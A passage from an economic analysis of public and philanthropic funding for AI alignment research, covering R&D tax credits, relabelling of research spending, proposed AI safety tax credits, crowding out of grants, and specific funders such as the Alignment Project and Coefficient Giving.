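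The US research credit is worth up to 20 percent of qualifying spending above a base amount, or 14 percent under a simpler method, according to *Research and development tax rules for AI companies*. Since July 2025, companies have also been able to deduct domestic research costs immediately instead of over five years. However, *Tax Incentives for Research and Development* (Rao and Simcoe, 2025) reports that complicated rules about the base leave most firms with an effective credit rate far below the official one.

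Economists measure the effect of these rules through the user cost of research, which combines the return investors require, the taxes on that return and the value the research loses as it goes out of date. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* estimates that corporate tax without incentives raises the user cost 7.4 percent above its level with no tax, and that the tax incentives bring it to 8.6 percent below that level.

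An ordinary tax credit helps only companies that owe tax, while a refundable credit also pays cash to companies that owe too little to use it. Small American start-ups can use the research credit to reduce their payroll taxes. Britain pays a 27 percent credit to small loss-making companies that do a lot of research, alongside a 20 percent credit for companies of all sizes (OECD, *Merged R&D Tax Relief / ERIS (UK)*, 2026). Coughter describes a working paper by Brandon Pecoraro and colleagues which found that the firms people regard as key innovators often receive much less from American tax incentives than the rules suggest.

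Universities and non-profits usually gain nothing from tax credits, because they owe little or no tax on their research and even refundable credits normally go to companies. They might benefit indirectly if a company could claim the credit on research it commissioned from them, but then the company would choose the topic. Tax credits therefore go mainly to developers that also do a lot of other work, rather than to specialist non-profits.

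A credit for all research would also do little for alignment. Suppose the example company with $100 million could claim a 20 percent credit on all its work. It would expand to $125 million of work, with the government paying $25 million, and would still put a tenth of the total, or $12.5 million, into alignment. It would spend the same amount on alignment if the government simply gave it $25 million. To change the company's priorities, the credit has to cover alignment research and exclude most other research.

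### How much more research do companies do?

Some of the best evidence that tax relief causes extra research comes from Britain, where a company's eligibility depended partly on the size of its assets. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023) used tax records and a change in the size limit to compare companies just below the new limit, which qualified, with otherwise similar companies just above it, which did not. If the first group does noticeably more research, the relief is probably the reason. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, would fail if companies had arranged their accounts to fall below the limit, but an earlier version of the paper, *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (2016), found no sign that they had done so before the change.

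The 2016 version put the price elasticity of research at about 2.6. It estimated that British business research would have been around 10 percent lower between 2006 and 2011 without the relief. The published version found that patenting also rose, even after adjusting for patent quality, and that the effects lasted up to seven years. Companies working on similar technologies also became more innovative.

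The British estimate is well above 1, but many others are below it. At an elasticity of 1, a subsidy adds as much research per dollar as a grant that displaces nothing. Comparisons of countries and industries usually give an elasticity of about 0.5, while several recent studies of individual firms give 1.5 to 4. Estimates from older firm-level studies are much smaller once researchers correct for publication bias, the tendency of striking results to get published more often than dull ones. The corrected elasticity for a firm's accumulated stock of research is only 0.13.

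The formula from the theory of subsidies turns each elasticity into a value for money. At a credit rate of 25 percent, the range is enormous:

| Evidence | Elasticity | Extra research per dollar of credit |
|---|---|---|
| Older firm-level studies, corrected for publication bias | 0.13 | $0.15 |
| Comparisons of countries and industries | 0.5 | $0.54 |
| Earlier studies cited by the Congressional Research Service | 1 | $1.00 |
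| Recent firm-level studies, low end | 1.5 | $1.40 |
| Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) | 2.6 | $2.11 |
| Recent firm-level studies, high end | 4 | $2.73 |

Company size probably explains part of the disagreement. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues think their elasticity is high because the companies near the limit were fairly small and many had trouble raising money. Rao and Simcoe also report growing evidence that small firms respond more, although large multinationals receive most of the tax relief. If small firms did a tenth of all research with an elasticity of 2.6, and large firms did the rest with an elasticity of 0.5, a 25 percent credit for everyone would buy about 80 cents of extra research per dollar. A study of only the small firms would find a much higher return.

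Also, the small British firms may not have been responding to the lower price of research. A company with a good project and no cash may start it when money arrives in any form. The published study attributes its large effects to firms short of cash, so a plain grant might have worked on them too.

Lack of cash is less likely to explain why a frontier developer neglects alignment. In *Catalytic Regulation*, the law professor Arbel (2026) argues that developers have plenty of money and that a credit would change where they put the next team of engineers or cluster of chips. His example is OpenAI, which in 2023 promised its team working on the control of superhuman systems 20 percent of the computing power it had then secured. Arbel says the team received 1 to 2 percent.

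A credit of ordinary size would not have closed that gap. A 25 percent discount would have raised the team's computing from 2 percent to 20 percent only if the elasticity were about 8, three times the British estimate of 2.6. With an elasticity of 2.6, the discount would have raised it to about 4.2 percent, and with 0.5, to 2.3 percent. Doubling a small team's computing could still be well worth the cost. But the calculation suggests OpenAI had reasons for its decision that a 25 percent discount would not have outweighed.

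By Pigou's standard, a 25 percent rate is right only for research that brings a quarter of its benefit to outsiders. Work on everyday reliability could fit that description, but research on rare catastrophes would need a much higher rate.

### Real research and relabelled research

Companies can respond to a research credit by doing more research or by relabelling existing costs as research. Researchers cannot distinguish the two from reported spending alone. *Firms' real and reporting responses to taxation* (Lester and Olbert, 2025) reviews both responses across business taxation.

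Spending figures may exaggerate the effect of research credits. *How Does Corporate Tax Policy Influence Innovation?*, a 2025 review from the Schaeffer Center at the University of Southern California, concludes that research tax policies increase spending but seem to have much more limited effects on innovation. Companies could produce that pattern by relabelling other costs as research, funding weaker projects or paying the same researchers more. The British study is more convincing than most on this point because it measures patents, which a company cannot obtain just by reclassifying its office costs.

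The best-known estimate of relabelling comes from China. After a 2008 reform, the government gave large tax cuts to firms whose research spending exceeded a set share of their sales, with the share depending on firm size. A firm slightly below its threshold could gain a great deal by reporting a little more research. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, used tax records to show that reported research rose substantially, but that part of the increase was other costs relabelled as research. An earlier summary by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) mentions administrative costs in particular.

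Chen and colleagues could not observe relabelling directly, so they built a model of how firms choose between real research and relabelling, and fitted it to the tax data. In their estimates, relabelling accounts for 24.2 percent of reported research. They also find that doubling real research raised a firm's productivity by 9 percent.

Relabelling on that scale can make a subsidy look much more effective than it is. Suppose a company spends $10 million on research before a 25 percent credit and reports $15 million afterwards. The credit costs $3.75 million, so each dollar of credit appears to have produced $1.33 of extra research. If 24.2 percent of the $15 million is relabelled, the company did only about $11.4 million of research, and each dollar of credit produced 37 cents of extra research. The Chinese figure may not carry over to other countries, because the rewards for crossing the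 threshold were unusually large and tax enforcement varies.

In policy simulations by Chen and colleagues, thresholds work better than ordinary credits when relabelling is common. A likely reason is that an ordinary credit pays for every relabelled dollar, whereas a firm far below a threshold gets nothing unless it reports much more research, which is hard to do just by relabelling administrative costs.

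### What counts as alignment research?

For an ordinary research tax credit, inspectors have to separate research from other spending, such as an office manager's salary. For an alignment credit, they would also have to separate alignment research from capabilities research, which is harder because the same people may do both on the same computers. Some work, such as RLHF, counts as both, so a developer could truthfully claim the credit for work that makes its product easier to sell.

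One way to avoid arguing about purposes would be to pay for results on safety tests, but those results can reflect general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of properties such as honesty or fairness, with measures of the models' general knowledge and reasoning. Many of the safety scores closely followed general capability and the amount of computing used in training. A developer could therefore improve its safety score by training a larger model and present the gain as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls "safetywashing".

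The models in that comparison are now old, and the tests that overlapped most with capability in 2024 may not be the ones that overlap most today. But the difficulty remains, and in April 2026 Arbel still treated it as the most serious objection to subsidising safety research.

*Safetywashing* proposes defining safety research by goals that can be separated empirically from general capability. A funder could apply this definition by rewarding only improvements that greater capability doesn't explain. Suppose models of a certain capability usually score 70 on an honesty test, and a new training method raises one of them to 78 without making it more capable in general. The funder could reward the extra 8 points. If the score rose to 78 only because the model was larger, the funder would pay nothing.

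The test would also direct money to neglected work. If a safety property improves each time developers train a larger model, they will probably supply more of it without a subsidy. But a correlation across models does not show what an individual project achieved, and the test would undervalue a method that made models both safer and more capable. It might give no credit to theoretical work or early attempts to understand a model's internal workings, because they do not immediately change any score. These are close to the exploratory projects that Trout expects companies to neglect.

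A subsidy that defines eligible research broadly also pays for product development, but a definition strict enough to exclude product development also excludes some of the research that most needs outside money.

### Proposals for a safety credit

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published the most specific proposal in March 2025. The group wanted Republicans in Congress to include it in that year's large tax and spending bill (Axios, 2025). The act Congress passed in July allowed faster deductions for all domestic research but did not include a credit for AI safety.

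Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes a 25 percent tax credit for qualifying research. The credit would expire after ten years. To claim it, a developer would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings and maintain a public policy on how it handles dangerous capabilities. The Treasury and the tax authority would run the scheme and could consult technical agencies about definitions.

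Alignment is one of eight qualifying areas, which also include data privacy, fairness, protecting systems from unauthorised access, and research on how people and AI work together. A developer already has strong reasons to keep rivals from stealing its models and to make its products pleasant to use, so it could qualify for the credit without doing any more alignment research.

The group's own example leaves the size of the credit unclear. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* describes a developer that spends $40 million on qualifying research and has 25 percent of that amount, $10 million, exempted from its taxable income. At a tax rate of 21 percent, the exemption would save the developer $2.1 million, or about 5 percent of what it spent. A true 25 percent credit would save it the full $10 million.

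The condition about last year's spending can be read in two ways. If the credit covers only the increase over last year, it gives a growing company almost no reason to spend more. An extra dollar this year earns 25 cents, but it also raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which cuts next year's credit by 25 cents. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the company gains about 2.3 cents from the delay. Rao and Simcoe note that the base of the general American research credit can discourage research over time in a similar way.

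Haykel's example applies the rate to the whole $40 million, which suggests that a company qualifies for the full credit once it beats last year's figure. A company that spent $40 million last year would then receive nothing for spending $40 million again and $10 million for spending one dollar more. China's scheme also used thresholds, but they depended on a firm's sales, so many firms needed a large increase in spending to reach them. With the threshold at last year's spending, any company with a steady budget could qualify by relabelling a single invoice. Fast-growing companies would pass the threshold anyway, so for them the scheme would work as an ordinary 25 percent subsidy.

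Requiring publication is a better safeguard. Other developers can use published findings, and outside researchers can judge whether the work was about safety. A company that had relabelled its administrative costs would have nothing to publish. The requirement is weaker against mixed projects, because a company could publish the safety part and withhold the commercially useful part. Requiring publication also makes the credit less attractive to a developer that would otherwise keep a useful method secret.

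*Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, proposes a broader scheme that combines a credit for AI safety research with tax incentives for customers who buy secure AI products. The scheme would also take tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. According to Narotzki, who reviewed a 2025 draft, it would cover spending on alignment research, tests against hostile inputs, methods for interpreting models, and staff training in secure design. In the draft, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel recommend starting with broad categories that officials can verify and refining them later, because they argue that waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research.

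Taking back the credit after a serious failure would make a company's right to it depend partly on results, and less on how safety research is defined. This could discourage companies from claiming the credit for worthless work that left their products dangerous. But it would do little about the rare catastrophes for which subsidies are most needed, since any repayment would come after the disaster.

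Abusing a safety credit can be simpler than Arbel assumes. He thinks abuse would be limited because developers already have every incentive to invest in capability, and it would be irrational to risk their reputations on elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy. But a company could attach a safety label to work it was doing anyway and collect 25 percent of the cost. Most of these labels would be defensible, so the company's reputation would be in little danger. Arbel and his co-author propose attestation and audits, which would do more to prevent false claims than honest claims for commercially useful work.

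Other tax proposals from the same period have little to do with alignment. A House bill described in FedScoop's *House bill seeks AI workforce tax credits, agency-led outreach* would give companies a 30 percent credit for training employees to use and build AI, up to $2,500 per employee a year. In late 2025 OpenAI asked the government to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centres, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). That would make everything a data centre does cheaper, including capability research. If Congress granted it without a safety credit, developers would have more computing but no new reason to use it for alignment.

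### Who decides?

Under an ordinary tax credit, the company classifies its own spending and the tax authority checks some claims later. This is quick, and no official has to choose between projects. But the tax authority needs a written rule that covers every claim, and Narotzki warns that its staff may lack the expertise to judge claims about AI.

The rules on rented computers show how slowly such definitions change. A company can claim the general American credit for computers it rents for research, as long as it is not the computer's "primary user". The Tax Adviser points out that neither the law nor the regulation on computer rental has changed since it was introduced. Andrew Leahey, a tax law scholar, argues in Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026) that the test makes little sense for AI companies that reserve capacity in somebody else's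 data centre. It is also unclear whether the "computer" is a chip, a rack or a whole section of the cloud. OpenAI asked the Treasury to change the rule in June 2026. Alignment researchers change their methods far more often than these rules change, so a definition written for today's work could soon exclude the most useful projects.

Approval in advance would reduce the guesswork. In May 2026, Britain began a one-year pilot that lets small and medium-sized companies ask the tax authority about difficult parts of a claim before submitting it, according to ACCA's *Research and Development tax relief update*. Few companies have used an existing service of this kind, which the law firm Bristows attributes partly to narrow eligibility rules and slow replies.

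Requiring pre-approval does not seem to make research tax credits less effective. *How Does the Evolution of R&D Tax Incentives Schemes Impact Their Effectiveness?* (Blandinières and Steinbrenner, 2021) pooled results from many studies and found that neither pre-approval nor a cap reduced companies' response to the credit. Uncertainty about the criteria probably did reduce it in the short run. The result on caps is consistent with the earlier example of a match with a low cap if most real caps are too high to affect many companies.

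The US tax credit for orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases, is a precedent for letting a specialist agency decide which research qualifies. Arbel and Eyal-Cohen model their own credit on it. A company can claim only for testing done after the Food and Drug Administration has designated the drug, according to the FDA's *Tax Credit for Testing Expenses for Drugs for Rare Diseases or Conditions*. The credit once covered up to half of these costs and now covers 25 percent, according to OMB's *Tax credit for orphan drug research*. A government AI institute could designate alignment projects in the same way. This would be harder than designating orphan drugs, because officials can count the patients who have a disease, and clinical trials are a distinct activity that companies rarely undertake except to test a treatment.

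Grant reviewers can judge each project without a general definition of alignment research. They can ask whether it would teach people something useful about making AI systems reliable, and whether the applicant would do it anyway. They can turn down an excellent proposal for reducing a chatbot's invented answers because the chatbot's developer will pay for that work. At least one bill in Congress takes this approach. Congress.wiki describes H.R. 6402 as a source of grants for research on safer AI models. However, reviewing takes time, and reviewers mostly see proposals rather than accounts, so they may not notice when a grant lets a company withdraw its own money from the research.

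The provider of compute credits can meter how much computing the recipient uses and when. The recipient can't pass off an office manager's salary as computing time, so the provider would avoid the kind of relabelling that Chen and colleagues found in China. But the provider can't tell from metering why someone trained a model, so it still needs reviewers to choose which projects receive credits and some way to check afterwards that the recipient ran them.

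## Do lump-sum grants add research or replace other money?

The company in the earlier example used most of an earmarked grant to replace its own spending on alignment research. A lump-sum grant can also replace money from other funders, an effect economists call crowding out. If a government gives a non-profit $1 million, a philanthropist who was about to give it the same amount may spend the money elsewhere. A non-profit that does only alignment research has no other work to move money to, so crowding out is the main way a grant to it can fail to pay for extra research.

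### Two donors who want the same thing

Suppose two philanthropists, A and B, each have $60 million a year to divide between alignment research and everything else they value. Neither minds who pays for the research. Each ranks the possibilities according to

U = ln x + ln G

where x is what that donor keeps for other uses and G is the total that alignment research receives from everybody. A donor does best when x equals G, so each aims for a total equal to half the sum of their own money and everyone else's gifts. Both therefore give $20 million and keep $40 million, and alignment research receives $40 million. Both would be happier if each gave $30 million, but neither gains by doing so alone.

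Now move $10 million from A to B. A gives $10 million less, B gives $10 million more, and the total stays at $40 million. B has become richer but gets less help from A, and the two changes cancel, so B can reach exactly the same combinations of x and G as before and has no reason to choose a different one. The same is true of A in reverse. Adding the two donors' conditions together gives

G = (w_A + w_B) / 3

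where w_A and w_B are the amounts they start with. Only the sum of the two matters.

Economists call this result neutrality. Warr established it in 1983, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian extended it to a general model of voluntary giving in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). It does not depend on the logarithms. In *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (2020), Faias, Moreno-García and Myles prove a version for any donors who want a larger total when they have more to spend, as long as no donor loses more than they were originally giving.

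A government grant can fail to add funding for the same reason. If the government taxes each donor $5 million and gives the $10 million to alignment research, each donor treats the tax as a gift already made and gives $5 million less, so the total is still $40 million.

| Situation | A gives ($m) | B gives ($m) | Outside grant ($m) | Total for alignment ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
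| $10m moves from A to B | 10 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| Tax of $5m each pays for a grant | 15 | 15 | 10 | 40 |
| A new funder gives $10m | 16.7 | 16.7 | 10 | 43.3 |
| $25m moves from A to B | 0 | 42.5 | 0 | 42.5 |

When the money comes from a new funder instead of from A and B, the two donors withdraw $6.7 million between them, so each new dollar adds 33 cents. With n donors like these, all of them still giving, additionality is 1/(n + 1). That is 50 cents on the dollar with one other donor and 10 cents with nine. In this model, a new funder therefore adds most when few others are paying for the same thing.

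### Why the offset is usually incomplete

In the last row of the table, A loses $25 million but was giving only $20 million, so A stops giving and has nothing left to cut. The total rises to $42.5 million because B adds more than A withdrew. Most people who would benefit from alignment research already give nothing to it, so they have no gifts to cut either. If the government took $3 million from them and spent it on alignment research, A and B would still cut their gifts by $2 million between them, and the total would rise by $1 million. With no other donors, it would rise by the full $3 million. Faias and colleagues cite a proof that a transfer from non-contributors to a contributor can leave everyone better off, including the people who paid, if each of them values the extra provision at more than it cost them.

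Donors may also care about their own gifts, not only the total, a motive economists call "warm glow". If A and B valued only their own giving, each would give $30 million whatever anyone else did, and a new funder's $10 million would add $10 million. If the grant were instead funded by taxing A and B $5 million each, it would still add $5 million, because each would cut their gift by only half of the tax. Foundations probably have some of this motive, since their staff want successes they can call their own. But a foundation that chooses grants by asking where its next dollar will do most good is deliberately trying to behave like the original A and B, who cared only about the total.

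Finally, donors cannot respond to a grant they have not heard about, and small donors seldom know what a charity received from the government this year. Even so, a grant may not raise the charity's total funding. Barbieri and Malueg show that when donors have private information, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than dollar for dollar.

Alignment research has few donors, and most of its money comes from professional grantmakers who can ask applicants for their accounts and talk to one another. This makes its funders better placed than an ordinary charity's donors to offset a new grant by cutting their own. But a grantmaker that stops funding one well-funded group will often fund another in the same field instead, in which case the field does not lose the money.

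### What charities do when a grant arrives

The best-known measurement of crowding out comes from the tax returns of 8,062 American charities between 1985 and 2002. The charities provided services such as housing, food and job training, and received an average of $787,000 in donations and $905,000 in government grants a year. *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) examined how much donations fell when the grants rose, and whether the donors or the charities were responsible.

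A simple comparison is misleading, because a hurricane brings a homeless shelter both grants and gifts. In the raw data, donations rise very slightly with grants. Andreoni and Payne therefore looked for changes in grants that had nothing to do with need, and used the seniority of each state's members of Congress, which affects how much federal money reaches the state. For changes in fundraising they used the charities' debts and the cost of their premises. Their main estimates combine three effects:

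- a dollar of grants reduces donations by 75.7 cents in all;
- a dollar of grants reduces spending on fundraising by 14.1 cents;
- a dollar less spent on fundraising reduces donations by $5.64.

Multiplying the last two figures gives a fall in donations of about 80 cents, slightly more than the whole effect. The difference is a 4-cent rise in what donors give when fundraising stays the same. So donations fell because the charities cut their fundraising, not because donors reacted to the government's grants by giving less. A charity that received $1,000 lost $757 in donations and saved $141 on fundraising, which left it with about $385 more for its work.

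The 76-cent estimate is uncertain, with a standard error that implies a plausible range of roughly 18 cents to $1.34. Congressional seniority is also a fairly weak predictor of grants, and the estimate changes with the sample. It falls to 55 cents without charities concerned with crime and the law, and rises to $1.26 when environmental charities are included. In the sample with environmental charities, donors' own reactions account for 28 percent of the fall in donations. The importance of fundraising is more robust to these changes than the size of the total effect.

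What a funder can do about crowding out depends on its cause. The funder can do little if donors deliberately offset a grant, but if charities stop fundraising, it can make continued fundraising a condition of the grant. Andreoni and Payne estimate that a charity that kept up its fundraising would keep its earlier donations and gain another $41 for each $1,000 of grant money.

Fundraising at an alignment group mostly consists of senior researchers writing applications and talking to grantmakers. Their time is worth more than what an ordinary charity spends on mailings and dinners, so a funder may be glad to free it. The donations a group stops seeking may also still go to AI safety. Andreoni and Payne measured gifts to each charity, but not what donors did with the money when nobody asked for it. Someone who is never asked to support a food bank may well spend the money on themselves, while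 a foundation with a budget for AI safety will probably fund another AI safety group.

British evidence is more encouraging. Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2014), in *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?*, studied 5,071 applications to a programme that gave National Lottery money to charities. About 61 percent succeeded, and the average grant was £151,295. They compared the incomes of winners and losers before and after the decision, then did the same for only those applicants that had narrowly won or lost. On average, the grants did not displace other income. Among charities with incomes between £100,000 and £1 million, there were signs that a pound of grant raised income by more than a pound, and the gains lasted well beyond the year of the award.

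The results were clearest for charities with incomes below £1 million a year. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that small charities have fewer other sources of similar sums. The effect of a typical grant is also easier to see in a small charity, where it was more than twice a year's income, than in one of the largest, where it was less than 1 percent. Most applicants proposed new activities, and a first grant can pay a new project's fixed costs so that other donors can then support it. In the American study, by contrast, much of the money probably went to programmes that already had donors.

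The British paper also cites evidence from Andreoni and Payne that foundations give a charity less after it wins a government grant. A grant can persuade an ordinary donor that a charity is good, but foundations have usually formed their own opinion. Alignment groups depend much more on foundations than on the public, so the reassuring finding about individual donors may not apply to them.

### What happens to the applicants who lose?

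Studies of research grants usually compare scientists who won a grant with similar scientists who did not. This is easier at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) than at most other funders, because committees score the applications and each institute funds the best ones in order until its budget runs out. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are nearly equal in quality, but only those above it get the money.

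*The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) applied this idea to applications for standard NIH grants between 1980 and 2000. Winning a grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent. Unsuccessful applicants still published about 14 papers in that time.

Jacob and Lefgren suggest that this return looks very low partly because scientists who lose out on an NIH grant find other funding. If so, the comparison is mostly between scientists with NIH money and scientists with money from another source.

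Comparing a funder's winners with the applicants it rejects can greatly understate what its grants add if other funders support many of those applicants. Suppose 100 laboratories apply to a large funder, which has money for 50, and a second funder supports 40 of the rest. A laboratory publishes 20 papers with a grant from either funder and 10 without one. The large funder's winners publish 20 papers each and the laboratories it rejects average 18, so a grant seems to add only two papers. If the large funder closed, however, the second could still support only 40 laboratories. Fifty fewer would have grants and each would publish ten fewer papers, so the large funder's grants add five times as many papers as the comparison suggests.

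So a small difference between winners and losers can mean that grants do little, or that losers are good at finding other money. Grants doing little would be a reason to spend less. But if losers find money elsewhere, we can infer very little from the difference about the value of the total budget, though it means that no single marginal grant decision matters much.

To get closer to the total effect, a study has to look at whole areas of research. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) divides NIH funding by disease, scientific approach and year, then counts how many applications in each area fell just above or just below the funding cutoff. If 20 applications in an area are close to the cutoff, about ten would be funded by chance, so an area where 13 are funded has received a windfall. The paper uses these chance differences between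 areas to estimate the effect of extra funding.

An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies, or roughly one patent for every two or three grants. To allow for crowding out, Azoulay and colleagues counted all company patents on related subjects, whether or not they cited NIH-funded work. If public research had only replaced what companies would have done, the total would not have risen. Half the new patents were for a different disease from the one the grant targeted, so an evaluation limited to the original disease would have missed them.

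Patents are a poor measure for alignment research, which usually ends in a paper or free software. Drug companies also have a reason to build on public research, because they can sell the result. Still, public funding of drug research is probably the closest available parallel to a government paying for research in an industry that does much of its own, and it led to more private invention.

The NIH results imply that rejection hurts alignment groups with few funders more than it hurts medical researchers. A medical researcher can apply to other government agencies, foundations and companies, but an alignment group that Coefficient Giving turns down may have no other funder of similar size. A study comparing the grantmaker's winners with its near misses would therefore probably find a larger effect than Jacob and Lefgren did. More of each grant goes to research that would otherwise go unfunded,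 but another funder is also less likely to correct a wrong rejection.

New philanthropists may reduce this dependence. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Only part of that would go to AI safety. TNW also points out that a fall in the value of AI companies would shrink several donors' budgets at once, so a group that lost one donor could not turn to the others.

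### Sixty small grants and one large one

In two recent examples of lump-sum funding, the Alignment Project spread £27 million over 60 projects, while Coefficient Giving gave $160 million, more than four times as much, to a single new organisation.

The Alignment Project received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60 of them. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000, and some recipients could also get computing time.

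The winners differ in what they would have done without the money. In one project, Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and others are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI. Economists of their standing have plenty of other subjects to study, so the grant may well have led to alignment research that nobody would otherwise have done. Another grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the "Scientist AI" system it was already developing. That grant probably let the work go faster or further, but it could also have replaced another donor's gift. This is less likely for the economists, because few donors would have thought of paying them.

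UK AISI could measure some of this at little cost by finding out what happened to the 41 shortlisted projects it rejected. If most never started, the grants probably caused most of the research they funded, but if most went ahead with other money, the grants mainly changed who paid. The sample is small and the funded projects were presumably better, but the results would still be better evidence about alignment research than studies of food banks.

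The rejected applicants have not had the second chance they might have expected. In February 2026 the British government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second round for that summer. By August the UK AI Security Institute's website for the project, *The Alignment Project*, said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it promised other academic grants.

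Coefficient Giving's $160 million went to Resolution, a non-profit established in June 2026 under the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution combines mathematical theory with experiments and intends to automate part of the work. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the sum into a "base" of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to other groups. The grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation.

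Resolution does not have to put in any money to get the conditional $52 million, so it is not a matching grant. If Resolution cannot find enough good researchers, the condition lets Coefficient Giving spend the money on another group instead of leaving it unused in Resolution's bank account. The condition also gives Resolution a reason to hire, which is useful if it would otherwise grow too slowly, but harmful if Resolution lowers its standards to reach a target.

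Resolution had no earlier donors to displace, and Coefficient Giving is initially its only funder. But new organisations often recruit from old ones. Within a couple of months, Resolution had merged with Timaeus, another AI safety group, and was approaching 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. Work that the Timaeus researchers would have done anyway is not additional just because Resolution now pays for it. The extra research comes from hiring people who would otherwise have worked on something else, and from giving better computing and closer collaboration to those who would have done similar work anyway.

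Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has shown results. This is the argument for seed funding, in which the first grant attracts later ones by paying the fixed costs and giving other donors something to judge. But other funders may see that Resolution is rich and has a committed patron, and decide that their money is needed elsewhere. The grant would then crowd out other funding for Resolution, though the field would lose nothing if that money went to equally good alignment research.

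Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. If a smaller donor supports a group that Coefficient Giving was about to fund, the donation in effect pays for Coefficient Giving's next choice. The smaller donor adds more by funding a group that Coefficient Giving would refuse or overlook. Such groups should exist, since Coefficient Giving expects to turn down many proposals, "even good ones".

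### Project grants and unrestricted support

A project grant pays for a particular piece of research, while unrestricted support lets an organisation decide how to spend the money. Coefficient Giving has long given both. In 2022, under its former name, it gave the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group, $1.25 million over two years for "general support", according to Longterm Wiki's page *Alignment Research Center*.

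The Alignment Project's terms are relatively strict. Applicants had to justify a detailed budget, and shortlisted applicants spent four weeks improving their proposals with an assigned adviser. According to *How to apply*, the UK AI Security Institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient reports on agreed milestones, and asks for a final evaluation. It pays in advance only in exceptional cases.

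These terms make it hard to take the money and do nothing, but a recipient who meets them might have done the project without the grant. The terms also favour applicants with savings. A one-year project that costs £600,000 needs about £50,000 for its first month of salaries and computing before any grant money arrives. A university can easily cover that, but a new non-profit with three staff may not be able to.

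Restricting a grant to a particular project brings the funder little if the group does only alignment research, and the group's leaders usually know better than the funder which experiment to do next. If a new model makes an experiment pointless, a group with unrestricted money can drop it, while a group with a project grant must renegotiate its milestones or finish work it no longer believes in. Unrestricted support leaves the choice of research to the group, so it suits groups whose judgement the funder already trusts.

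A university department has many other uses for money, so a project grant is more useful there, especially if it pays for research the department would not otherwise have done, such as an economist's first work on alignment.

Project grants may also displace less money from other donors. An unrestricted grant makes the whole organisation look better funded, so its other donors may decide that it needs their money less. A grant for a new project leaves the existing work as short of money as before. This may partly explain why the British lottery grants, most of which paid for new activities, did not displace other income.

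### Do outside grants let developers do less?

If a foundation pays a non-profit for research that a frontier developer needs, the developer can read the results instead of paying for the research itself. Even when the non-profit spends the whole grant as promised, part of the effect is to free the developer's money for other work.

The company in the earlier example, which spends $10 million of its $100 million on alignment research, gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose a foundation gives $10 million to a non-profit, and each dollar of the non-profit's research is as useful to the company as k dollars of its own. With the same preferences as before, the company cuts its own alignment research by

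0.9 × k × $10 million

If k is 1, the company cuts $9 million, and total spending on alignment research rises from $10 million to only $11 million, the same as when the funder gave the company an earmarked $10 million. A grant to a specialist non-profit therefore displaces just as much company spending if the non-profit does work the company would otherwise have done. If k is 0.2, the company cuts $1.8 million and the total rises to $18.2 million. If k is zero, the company cuts nothing and the total rises to $20 million.

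Outside research can also lead a developer to do more research of its own. A non-profit that invents a promising way to detect deception in a small model gives developers a reason to try it on large ones, just as public medical research gave drug companies something to develop. The model above leaves out this effect, so it probably overstates the cuts developers make when the outside research is at an early stage. It is more accurate when they can use that research as it stands.

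OpenAI describes its support for outside research as additional. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a grant of $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, to the Alignment Project. This is about a fifth of the fund and would pay for around 12 projects of average size. OpenAI says the grant did not influence the selection and increased the number of already vetted projects that the fund could support. It also says that its researchers concentrate on work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, while outsiders are well placed to explore theory and unusual ideas. If this division of labour is accurate, k is low for most of the 60 projects.

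This is OpenAI's own account of its gift, and no public data could confirm it. Checking it would require knowing what OpenAI spent on alignment research before and after the gift, and what it would have spent otherwise. The gift is at least too small to hide a large cut in spending, since it is about 0.15 percent of Trout's estimate of OpenAI's research spending in 2024.

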